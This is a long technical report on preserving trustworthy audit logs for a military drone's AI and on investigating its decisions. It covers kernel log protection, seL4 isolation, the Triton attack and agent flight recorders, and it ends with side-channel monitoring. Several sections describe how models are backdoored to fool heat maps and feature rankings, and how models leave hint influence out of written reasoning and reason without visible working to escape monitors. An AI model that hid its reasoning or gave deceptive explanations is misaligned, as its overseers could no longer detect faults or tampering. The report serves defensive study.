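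In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) objected that HardLog's window is too long and its log contains too little. On their computer, a simple attack took about 5 milliseconds to load a small piece of code into the kernel and overwrite a known memory address. The two fastest attacks that Mishra and Sekar timed also fit inside HardLog's window.

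Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel and worked out what share of each exploit's system calls would appear in the log under seven common sets of logging rules. The best set, which HardLog and other research systems use, captured 15.4% on average. Rules based on the US Defense Department's industrial security manual captured 12.4%, and they recorded nothing for 77 of the exploits.

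These averages may understate how useful the logs are. An investigator can learn more from a single entry showing that an unknown program started than from fifty about routine memory requests, and the research rules completely missed only 11 exploits. However, the exploits used 146 different system calls, so a short list could not cover them all, and attackers who know the list can try to avoid the calls on it.

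Gandhi and colleagues' own system, OmniLog, records every system call and lets none proceed until its entry is safe. The delay is tolerable because the entry does not have to leave the computer. The operating system passes it to a small monitor in the more privileged layer, which copies it into protected memory and returns control. Each processor core has two buffers, so one can fill while the monitor's companion software writes the other to a protected drive. The average slowdown was 3.2% on an Arm board and 3.6% on a desktop computer. The Arm board had four cores and 3 gigabytes of memory, so it is a better guide to a drone's mission computer than a large server would be.

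OmniLog gains this speed by keeping recent entries in memory, which loses its contents without power. If an intruder orders a restart, the monitor first writes the buffers to the drive, but it cannot do so if the power fails suddenly. The monitor normally starts writing when a buffer is full, so on a drone that logs little, the latest entries could stay in memory for some time. An intruder might erase them by crashing the aircraft. HardLog's separately powered device would be more likely to keep them, if it survived the crash.

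Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, agreed that 15 milliseconds is too long. They reproduced an attack on a Linux flaw called Dirty Pipe that deleted the logs within about 12 milliseconds, so a 15-millisecond window left no trace of it. They cautioned that most kernel attacks would not necessarily succeed within that time, but nobody had tuned the exploit for speed.

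Zhang and colleagues also found OmniLog's method too slow under heavy load. When they logged application and network activity as well as system calls, it slowed a web server by 15%, a MySQL database by 27% and Redis by 53%. OmniLog's much lower average slowdown comes from logging only system calls, across a wider mix of programs. They considered the privileged layer a risk too. About 72% of published flaws in KVM, the hypervisor in OmniLog's desktop prototype, can lead to an attack on the host machine, which would endanger the protected log.

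HitchHiker lets log entries collect in ordinary memory for a short, adjustable time and then withdraws the operating system's permission to change that memory, which is quicker than copying the data. A hardware timer triggers the change, and the system protects it from delays that an attacker without root access might try to cause. The longest time that entries stayed exposed was between 0.1 and 1 millisecond, depending on the setting. HitchHiker also leaves out functions that log protection does not need, which makes the code that users have to trust at least nine times smaller than in earlier systems. In the hardest test, with the 1-millisecond setting, at least 97% of entries survived, and the missing ones concerned only the attack's last step.

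| System | Where it protects entries | Longest exposure | Average slowdown in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | Separate USB device | None at critical calls, otherwise 15 ms | 6.3% |
| OmniLog | Protected memory, then a protected drive | None | 3.2% to 3.6% |
| HitchHiker | Protected memory, then a protected drive | 0.1 to 1 ms | About 6% |

The slowdowns can't be compared directly because the teams used different programs and logged different events. On the drone, each of the three systems would probably preserve the entry about the unknown program that arrived at 13:57, but none would prevent the false "military truck" entry after the takeover.

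### Making a compromised device deliver its report

An intruder who cannot alter a protected log may still be able to stop it from leaving the machine. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024), in *TRACES*, solved this problem for microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers that run sensors, motors and similar parts. Their design uses TrustZone to split the chip into a protected part and a main part, and the protected part decides when the main part may run. It works in five steps:

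1. The protected software hashes the main program and locks it against changes.
2. As the program runs, extra instructions record which path it takes through its code. If an attacker diverts it, the record shows a path that the original program does not allow.
3. The protected software takes over when a timer runs out, the task ends or the record fills up. It authenticates the record and the hash with a secret key and sends them to a trusted verifier, which could be the drone's ground station.
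4. The main program stays paused until an authenticated reply arrives. If none comes, the protected software sends the report again. Restarting the chip does not help the intruder, because the protected software always starts first and resumes sending.
5. The verifier either lets the program continue or orders a repair, such as erasing the memory, installing a patch or shutting the device down.

The intruder cannot disable the timer or interrupt the protected software. Delivery is guaranteed only if messages eventually get through, so an enemy who jams the radio can keep the device paused. Recording every branch also takes time. In the tests, eight small tasks took 2 to 22 times as long, and the task that slowed the most went from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds.

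A flight controller cannot stop in mid-air to wait for a reply. Caulfield and colleagues therefore suggest a looser rule for time-critical devices: the program keeps running until the next timer interval, when the device resends the unconfirmed record along with the new one. This gives a hijacked program an extra interval in which to do harm. Waiting for a reply makes more sense for a part that is safe when it does nothing, such as a camera mount. TRACES also supports only simple single-core chips, so it could supervise some of the parts that the drone's AI controls, but not the AI itself.

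### A helicopter with the attackers already inside

The privileged layer is secure only if its software has no flaw that an attacker can use. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an unusually hard test of this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Like the example drone, it had a mission computer for the radio and camera and a separate flight computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that when the programme began, professional testers broke into the original software within an hour. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

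The project rebuilt the mission computer around seL4, an operating-system kernel with only about 10,000 lines of code. seL4 is more general than a separation kernel, whose main job is to divide a computer into partitions and control which of them can exchange messages, but it can do that job too. Its developers have written computer-checked mathematical proofs that the code enforces the divisions.

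*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers converted the existing system in stages. They first ran all the old software in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which by itself added no security. Then they split it into several partitions with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important functions, including communications and encryption, in a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The camera software, which the engineers expected to have flaws, stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition. It could send data to the mission management software, which checked the data, but it could not access that software's memory. The flight computer's hardware required a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. The project team accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer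 from the outside world.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the testers had six weeks to break into the rebuilt system and failed. The programme then gave them root access inside the camera partition, and they also had the source code and design documents. They still could not get out of the partition, on the ground or in flight with test pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues quote the testers' final report, which found no "security isolation compromises" in the formally verified components.

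During the flight tests, the testers attacked the helicopter through its recorder by plugging a device carrying a virus into the USB socket for the drive that stored its logs. As the project's Darren Cofer explained in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the virus was designed to infect the data-logging software and then order the camera to stow itself, forcing the crew to abort the mission. In another attack, malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints. The rebuilt system stopped both attacks. A recorder can give an intruder a way in, particularly if maintenance staff regularly plug devices into it.

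HACMS tested whether partitions contain an attacker. It did not test whether they preserve a log, but the same design could protect a recorder. If the AI ran in one partition and the recorder in another, an intruder with root access in the AI's partition could add entries but not change old ones. However, the proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one partition can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. They also assume that the hardware works as specified.

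The project also did not protect against valid but harmful messages. It assumed that an authorized user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that someone who has taken over a ground station could therefore order a drone to open its parachute while climbing. They added a checker that rejects such commands, and used seL4 to keep compromised network software from bypassing it. A recorder has a similar weakness, but a format check would not fix it, because "military truck" is as well formed an entry as "bus". The recorder can check which is true only if it gets the camera frame from another source.

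### When the independent system falls too

Separate hardware can also fail if the network around it is poorly arranged. Many industrial plants have safety controllers, specialized computers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The US cybersecurity agency CISA explains in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) that these controllers often have several main processors and constantly check themselves for faults. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to take over the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East.

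The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the TRITON attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved through the plant's office and control networks to the safety system, where the malware gave them complete remote control. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reported that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network against recommended practice. Staff had also left the controller's physical key in the position that allows new programs to be loaded.

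The plant survived largely because the attackers made mistakes. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the intruders. According to the FBI, the attackers later regained access to a file server to learn how the plant had responded, so the records of the investigation also became a target.

Extra processors help when one of them breaks, because breakdowns tend to happen one at a time, but they protect much less against malware that works on all of them. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault or attack disables two supposedly independent components together. Such a failure can undo most of the benefit of a separate recorder. Suppose an intruder takes over the drone's mission computer on one flight in 100, and its recorder also on one flight in 100. If the break-ins are unrelated,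 the intruder controls both on about one flight in 10,000. But if a tenth of the break-ins to the mission computer come through a maintenance laptop that also infects the recorder, the intruder controls both on at least one flight in 1,000.

Shared software creates the same risk. HardLog's prototype ran Linux on both the monitored computer and the recorder, so an attacker might have been able to use a single flaw to compromise both. Ahmad and colleagues chose Linux for convenience and suggest a formally verified kernel or a very small operating system for a finished device. Parts from a different supplier would also help protect against an implant in the supply chain, but they require a second set of spares and more training for maintenance staff.

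After the Triton attack, the FBI advised plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and never connect the workstations that program them to any other network. It also recommended one-way gateways, which let a safety system send data out but block all input. A recorder can't use a gateway in quite the same way, because it has to accept input from the computer it monitors, which an intruder may control. A one-way link can stop information from leaking back to that computer, but the recorder's software must still safely handle anything the intruder sends.

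### Equipment that an enemy can capture

The measurements for HardLog, OmniLog, HitchHiker and TRACES all assume that the attacker does not open the hardware. HardLog excludes all physical attacks, while TRACES excludes invasive ones that modify the hardware. OmniLog and HitchHiker assume that the hardware is trustworthy and consider only remote attackers. This assumption is poor for a drone that may come down in enemy territory, where the enemy could open it. It is reasonable for a server in a guarded headquarters, although an insider there may have a key to the room.

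The prototypes depend on physical protection. HardLog's recorder keeps its log and the key that identifies the device on a removable solid-state drive, and OmniLog's Arm version writes its log to an SD card. Whoever holds the aircraft could remove the drive or the card and edit the log on another computer. With HardLog's key, they could also pose as the genuine recorder. TRACES keeps its key inside the chip, where it is harder to reach, but a laboratory that extracted the key could authenticate false reports.

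Tamper-detecting enclosures can make tampering harder, and seals made with keys the recorder has since erased would still reveal changes to older entries. But only a copy held elsewhere is certain to survive the loss of the aircraft. That copy need not contain everything. If each record of a proposal or an operator's decision takes up 500 bytes, 1,000 of them total half a megabyte, which even a slow radio link of 100 kilobits per second could send in 40 seconds. The drone could send these records as they are made and keep the much larger system log on board, where it would be available to investigators if they recovered the wreck first.

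## Recording an AI's decisions and judging its explanations

A separate recorder protects the entries it receives, but those entries may omit the information needed to reconstruct a decision. Operating-system logs list the programs that started and the files they opened, but not which camera frame the drone's AI received at 14:07, which label it produced, or what the operator saw before approving the proposal. An investigator needs a record of these details, stored where neither the AI nor its computer can alter it.

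### What to record

That record should cover the AI's input, the exact version of the model, its settings, its output, any tools it used and what they returned, and the human approval. Leaving out even a minor setting can make a decision impossible to interpret. Suppose the drone's AI proposes only vehicles it scores at 0.50 or higher, and it proposes nothing as it passes a truck. Without the score and the threshold, an investigator cannot tell whether the AI missed the truck completely or scored it at 0.49.

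The Agent Flight Recorder, the tamper-evident log from Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores eight fields for each action. They designed it for software agents that use tools, but the fields also fit a proposal from the drone.

| Field | What it holds | Example from 14:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Report a vehicle as "military truck" |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the action, and their verdicts | Restricted-area rule, version 12: allowed |
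| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what prompt they saw | Operator 7, 14:07:31, a box and label on a distant vehicle |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | Follow the vehicle with the camera |
| Effects | What changed or came back | Camera turned 12 degrees |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources the model used | Camera frame 22030, map of the area |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the software and its tools | Vehicle-detection software, version 3.1 |
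| Delegation provenance | Who asked for the action, and with what authority | Ground station's order to search the road |

The human-approval field preserves the prompt that the approver saw, which is relevant to Mysyshyn's complaint that approvers often lack the information to challenge a recommendation. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack on an agent, a text search for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the attack and wrote the queries themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

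Nobody can recreate a camera frame from its hash, so the recorder has to keep the image too. Keeping only the frames behind proposals would lose the evidence about vehicles that the AI ignored, including any that an implant had trained it to ignore. At one frame a second and 200 kilobytes per frame, all the frames from a ten-hour flight take up 7.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### Capture points outside the AI

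A capture point is a place outside the AI through which its inputs or actions must pass and where a recorder copies them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model inside an agent to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel. That software handles every tool call, so it is a natural capture point. However, in all four agents tested, the checks on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the checks, and a recorder in the same place would be just as exposed.

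*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for systems in which several AI agents work together. The agents under investigation usually produce the record themselves, so HANSARD moves the recording out of their reach. It has five capture points, which an agent must pass through to act at all.

| Capture point | What passes through it | Nearest equivalent on the drone |
|---|---|---|
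| Model invocation | What the model receives and what it answers | Camera frames in, labels out |
| Tool call | Requests to other software or equipment | Commands to turn the camera or add a waypoint |
| Message between agents | What one agent sends another | Vehicle positions for a second drone |
| Memory write | What an agent stores for later use | Changes to the list of known vehicles |
| Delegation | Tasks that one party hands to another | Ground station's order to search a road |

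A small recording program, called a witness, runs at each point. Witnesses are not AI agents and do not act on the content they copy, so an instruction hidden in a message has no effect on them. Each witness signs its entries with a key held in a protected part of the processor and links them in a hash chain, and the hashes are anchored in a public log.

Some of these points would be safer than others on the drone. Camera frames reach the mission computer by cable, so a splitter on the cable can send the recorder copies that bypass the computer. Proposals leave by radio, and a separate chip could copy them on the way out. But the list of known vehicles never leaves the mission computer. Software to record that list would have to run in the processor's more privileged layer, and its record would be only as safe as that layer.

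Sardianos and colleagues also want the organization that deploys the system to sign a statement beforehand listing which channels have a witness and which are known to lack one. An investigator who finds no record of the vehicle list could then tell whether someone removed the record or nobody had arranged to keep one.

### Numbering entries to expose gaps

To reveal missing entries, each HANSARD witness numbers the entries on its own channel and never reuses a number. Suppose the drone has one witness on the camera cable and others at the radio, for proposals going down and commands coming up. The camera witness has saved a frame every second since 08:00. Around 14:07, the recorder receives these entries, among others:

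| Channel and number | Time on the recorder's clock | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 22029 | 14:07:09 | Empty road |
| Camera 22030 | 14:07:10 | Bus |
| Proposal 19 | 14:07:11 | "Military truck", from frame 22030 |
| Camera 22031 | 14:07:11 | Bus |
| Command 44 | 14:07:31 | Operator approves proposal 19 |
| Proposal 20 | 14:09:02 | "White van", from frame 22141 |

The false label stands out because the saved frame shows a bus. An attacker could try to hide the mismatch in several ways, and numbering does not expose all of them.

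| What the attacker does | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| Deletes frame 22030 from the recorder | The camera numbers jump from 22029 to 22031 |
| Deletes it and renumbers the later frames | The signatures on the later frames no longer match |
| Makes the mission computer cite frame 6000, a real truck, as the source of proposal 19 | Frame 6000 dates from 09:40, more than four hours before the proposal |
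| Deletes proposal 20, the latest on its channel | No gap until proposal 21 arrives |
| Blocks a proposal before it reaches the radio | No gap, because the witness never numbered it |
| Sends a message through a second radio that has no witness | No gap |

Numbering reveals deletions from a channel that has a witness, and can do so during the flight, as soon as the next entry arrives. Deletions would be detected sooner if the witness wrote an entry every few seconds, even when nothing happened. Messages on channels without a witness go undetected, so the designers have to find all the channels first.

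An attacker who controls a witness can leave out an entry before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this within a single organization. A design can only make the false record conflict with someone else's. For example, if the ground station received 20 proposals and the drone's recorder holds 19, one of the two records is wrong.

The Agent Flight Recorder also numbers and chains its entries, but it expressly does not guarantee a complete record, because actions can bypass the software that sends it data. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running that software in protected hardware, which could prove to outsiders that the software is the published version. This would make a bypass harder, but they have not built this design.

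### Complete records under heavy load

HANSARD is also still a design on paper, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether it would be practical at full working speed. Other researchers have tested working systems and found that some lose records even without an attack. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a log file shared by several programs. The log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote at the same time, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Using a lock that let only one program write at a time, and forcing each record onto the disk, stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so someone has to count them separately.

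The drone's witnesses might share a log file in the same way. Gaps in their numbering would reveal this kind of loss only if each witness numbered its entries before sending them to the file. If the file's software numbered entries on arrival, a lost entry would leave no gap.

Entries must also survive a crash, and ensuring this can take far longer than sealing them. For *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a program that checks AI requests against a policy and signs a receipt for each record. The receipt shows whether the record had reached storage when the program issued the receipt.

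| When the program issues the receipt | Requests per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the record reaches storage | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| After the record reaches storage | About 242 | 16 ms |

These figures are for four parallel workers. Adding workers did not help once every record had to reach storage, because the program writes records in strict order. A single worker waited only about 4 milliseconds. After a restart, the program checks the record numbers and rejects a log with a gap. If a write fails, the program stops instead of skipping a number, and stopping would be a problem in flight.

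A drone that saves one frame a second and makes a few proposals a minute would stay well below 242 records per second, although its frames are larger than the test records and its storage may be slower than the Apple test computer's. A headquarters running hundreds of agents could exceed that limit. It might then force only important records, such as approvals, onto the disk immediately.

The Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Roughly one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the program also sealed a batch and signed it for anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the program on one computer, using mostly synthetic events. Like other logging software, their program and Beshane's would be safer on a separate recorder.

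### Heat maps and feature rankings

Even a complete record shows only what the AI received and what it produced. To find out why it produced that output, people may look at a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the output, or at a feature ranking, which orders the columns of a table by their influence. They may also read the reasoning a language model writes, or rerun the decision with one input changed. Heat maps, rankings and written reasoning can all mislead, even when nobody has broken into the computer.

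Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deceived two popular ranking methods. Both methods feed the model many altered copies of a case and observe how its output changes. Altered copies tend to look unnatural, and a program can learn to recognize them. The team therefore built a model e that behaves differently on the copies:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

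Here f was a biased model, such as one that predicted reoffending from race alone, and ψ was a harmless model that used an unrelated feature. Real people got the biased predictions, but the feature rankings mostly put the unrelated feature first.

Heat maps have a similar weakness. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, changed photographs too slightly for people to notice. The heat maps turned into patterns the researchers had chosen, while the model's output stayed nearly the same. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained image models to give a wrong answer whenever a small mark appeared in the picture. The models could still produce the heat map for the unmarked picture.

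These researchers set out to deceive, so their results do not show that heat maps usually mislead. But someone who supplies a military with a doctored model has the same aim. A mark on the roof of a bus could make such a model report a truck while the heat map highlights the wheels. An intruder with full control of the drone's mission computer could send the operator any heat map they chose, even without a doctored model.

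### Reasoning that the model writes

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that the user prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

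At the lower end of that range, a reader can infer little from an account that mentions no outside influence. Suppose a hint influenced half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the model acknowledges the hint in 39.7% of the answers it influenced, there is still a 38% chance that a hint influenced an answer that mentions none. If it acknowledges the hint in 89.9% of them, the chance falls to 9%.

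A recorder that kept only a model's final answer would miss much of the evidence. Many models produce long working, which users normally do not see, before giving a short answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a search for words connected with the hints found them in 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answers. A keyword search is crude, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it, but the difference is large.

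However, keeping a record of the AI's reasoning is not always possible. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their log because it varies between models and versions and raises privacy concerns. Suppliers may also forbid customers to store it.

Models may also come to write down less of what matters. Developers often have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In December 2026, AISI published results from its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

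One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving out content that testers told them to omit, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

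OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. The company's researchers measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. They acknowledged that both measures are imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Written reasoning is still worth monitoring for now. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that such monitoring, like every known oversight method, misses some misbehavior, and recommended using it alongside other methods.

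### Checking the model's account on another machine

An investigator can use a model's explanation without believing it. HANSARD stores an agent's explanation as something that needs explaining, and does not treat it as evidence of a cause. The reason attached to the drone's 14:07 proposal contains three claims: that the vehicle had six wheels, that it had a canvas cover, and that it was travelling in convoy. The investigator can check all three against camera frame 22030 and the frames around it, which show a single bus. The false reason is then evidence of a fault or an attack.

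The investigator can also produce a fresh explanation on a separate machine:

1. Take frame 22030 from the recorder and check its seal.
2. On a computer with no connection to the drone, load the approved version of the model and compare its hash with a trusted copy of the hash.
3. Run the model on the frame with the recorded settings.
4. Compare the new label with the one in proposal 19.
5. Compute a new heat map and compare it with the reason that the operator saw.

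If the model labels the frame "bus", the original "military truck" label probably did not come from the approved model working on that frame, and the investigator should look for tampering on the mission computer. If the model again labels it "military truck", the mistake probably lies in the model, and the new heat map may help the investigator find it. The comparison is fair only if the record includes everything the model used, such as the earlier frames for a model that tracks vehicles across several frames.

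Running the approved model on a separate computer protects against an intruder on the drone, but not against a supplier who tampered with the model, because the separate computer would run the same tampered model. In that case, a person who looks at the frame and sees a bus provides better evidence, and a second model from a different supplier may too.

### Changing one thing and running the decision again

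A heat map highlights the parts of an input that may have influenced a decision, and a counterfactual test checks this by changing those parts. If the drone's AI may have relied on a vehicle's shadow, the investigator can edit the shadow out of the frame and run the model again. A different label would show that the shadow mattered, whatever reason the AI gave in writing. A clumsy edit could also change the label, so the investigator should try several ways of removing the shadow.

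Failures are harder to diagnose in agents that work through many steps, because any step could contain the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely coincided with it. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving agents automatically, supports this with experiments in which reading a recorded run revealed the kind of failure far more reliably than the step at fault.

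Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead changes one step, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how the outcomes shift. Sardianos and colleagues express the effect of an event X as a difference between two probabilities:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

Suppose an AI agent at headquarters recommended the wrong convoy as a target, and investigators suspect that one intelligence report caused the error. They rerun the case 100 times with the report, and the agent picks the wrong convoy 90 times. In another 100 reruns without the report, it does so 20 times. The report's effect is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, with a margin of error of about 0.10.

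Rerunning a case can change its outcome even if nobody alters a step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with placebo reruns, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there. If a failure recurs in 60 of 100 placebo reruns and in 40 of 100 reruns with a corrected action, the correction lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points. Comparing the corrected reruns with only the original failure would put the reduction at 60 points.

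Removing one event at a time does not work when several agents could each have caused the harm. If two agents independently recommend the wrong convoy, taking away either one changes nothing, so each seems blameless. Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents, and they propose a measure that would reveal it:

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents)

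For the two independent agents, removing both prevents the harm but removing only one does not, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If one agent had passed its result to the other, removing either one would have prevented the harm, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 means the agents caused the harm together. It does not mean that anyone planned it, because designers also duplicate components for reliability. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real cases.

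Sardianos and colleagues would limit investigators' claims to what the evidence supports. From an unsealed log, investigators could only form a hypothesis. With a sealed log that has no gaps, they could describe what happened, but they would also need reruns to claim what caused it. To name a responsible organization, they would need matching records from independent witnesses in separate organizations.

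### Why a rerun may not match the original

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Jing gave three models the same 150 cases five times each, at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Depending on the model, the repeated answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. The drone's vision model would probably be more consistent because it scores a frame directly instead of composing text, although different chips may round its calculations differently.

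The system around the model can also differ from the original when restored, in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and ran a fixed program in place of an AI. The restored copies had the same hashes as the saved states, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers.

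The error was hard to notice because restored copies of the same state always behaved alike and every run still ended with the same final result. Only a step-by-step comparison with the original run revealed it. Once the two researchers also saved the position, all 24 continuations matched.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed tasks. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals, and 68 matched when they also reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in text about logins. When only the final database and the test result had to match, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the added resets.

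An investigator therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, and even reruns that match closely can still differ in other ways. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, two reruns produced the same outputs and the same database contents. But the same new command then changed the two databases differently because their random-number generators were in different states.

To make reruns possible, HANSARD would store the random seed, the model's settings, a hash of its version, and every response from a tool. The rerun would use the recorded responses instead of contacting the real tools, since a real tool might move a camera or send an order. If an exact rerun is impossible, investigators would run the case many times and report the range of results. Neither method works if the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier has changed it without notice, and nobody kept the old version.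 Sardianos and colleagues think investigators should then make no claim about causes.

### Using explanations to find faults

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the people who design AI systems and work out why they fail. Soldiers who use a system need to predict when it will work or fail, which they can learn through training, much as handlers learn to work with animals in combat. Wood also warns that explanations may lead users to underestimate how likely a system is to be wrong, and that armed forces may treat providing them as a formality.

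The evidence on altered heat maps and missing reasons gives soldiers another cause for caution, but it matters less to engineers working with a trusted model and unaltered images. If heat maps from a hundred test flights keep highlighting shadows, the engineers have probably found a fault. They can confirm it by editing the shadows out, then retrain the model before it flies again. Explanations can also help with faults that appear later, because a system in the field may encounter vehicles and weather that its designers never tested. The operator at 14:07 had only a distant view of the vehicle and would probably have gained more from a closer picture than from a sentence about its wheels.

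## Using physical sensors to detect that a system has been taken over

An intruder with full control of a computer can make it report perfect health. The same intruder cannot stop the processor from drawing current and giving off radio waves, and an aircraft that follows false orders still has to move. Physical measurements can therefore support an alert that does not depend on anything the computer reports. One method listens to a processor's emissions to check which software is running. Another compares a vehicle's motion with the motion that its orders should have produced. (Sensors that detect someone opening the case do a different job.)

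### Listening to a processor

Every instruction makes a processor draw a slightly different current, and changing currents give off radio waves. DARPA's *LADS* describes a completed research programme that tried to use such side effects for security. The monitor was separate from the device it protected, and was supposed to use the device's electromagnetic waves, sound, power consumption and heat to work out which software was running, down to the function or even the instruction. The programme concentrated on small embedded devices, which often lack the memory and processing power to run their own security software.

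Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)*, describe one LADS project, which Georgia Tech and the defense company Northrop Grumman ran from 2016 to 2020. Their monitor takes advantage of the fact that programs spend most of their time in loops. If one pass through a loop takes time P, the emissions repeat every P seconds. A radio receiver then shows peaks on either side of the processor's clock frequency, with a spacing of

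Δf = 1/P

On a small Linux board with a 1.008 GHz clock, the peaks were about 1.95 MHz apart, so each pass took about 514 nanoseconds. If malware added 51 nanoseconds of instructions to each pass, the spacing would shrink to about 1.77 MHz. The monitor can detect that shift without any information about the malware.

CAMELIA works in five steps:

1. An antenna picks up the emissions. A small coil is enough a few centimetres from the processor, while a distance of several metres requires a directional antenna. The receiver amplifies the signal and suppresses other sources.
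2. The monitor splits the signal into channels that carry information about different parts of the computer, such as the processor and the memory.
3. Before the device goes into service, engineers run the approved program on a clean copy. The monitor learns the pattern of each stage of the program and the order in which the stages may follow one another. Most of the malware tests used seven training runs.
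4. In service, the monitor cuts the incoming signal into samples of about a quarter of a millisecond and compares each one with the patterns it has learned.
5. It raises an alarm if several samples in a row match nothing, or if the stages come in a forbidden order. A single odd sample may only be an interrupt, a brief pause in which the processor deals with something else.

Doubtful cases go to a slower analysis that follows the program through short blocks of code. A third level collects statistics over many repetitions to find changes as small as one replaced instruction.

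A test on a hospital syringe pump shows why the order of stages matters. The pump's controller reads a command, checks that it is genuine, and then moves the syringe. The attack made it skip the check and move the syringe immediately. The code that moved the syringe was approved and had a familiar pattern, but it ran too early, so the monitor raised an alarm within 2 milliseconds of the start of the attack. All the log-disabling attacks that Mishra and Sekar timed took longer than that, although their computers ran far more complicated software.

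| Device | What the attack did | Attacked runs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe pump | Skipped the check on commands | 1,000 of 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 clean runs |
| Temperature controller of a soldering iron | Falsified the record of recent temperatures | 25 of 25 | Not given separately |
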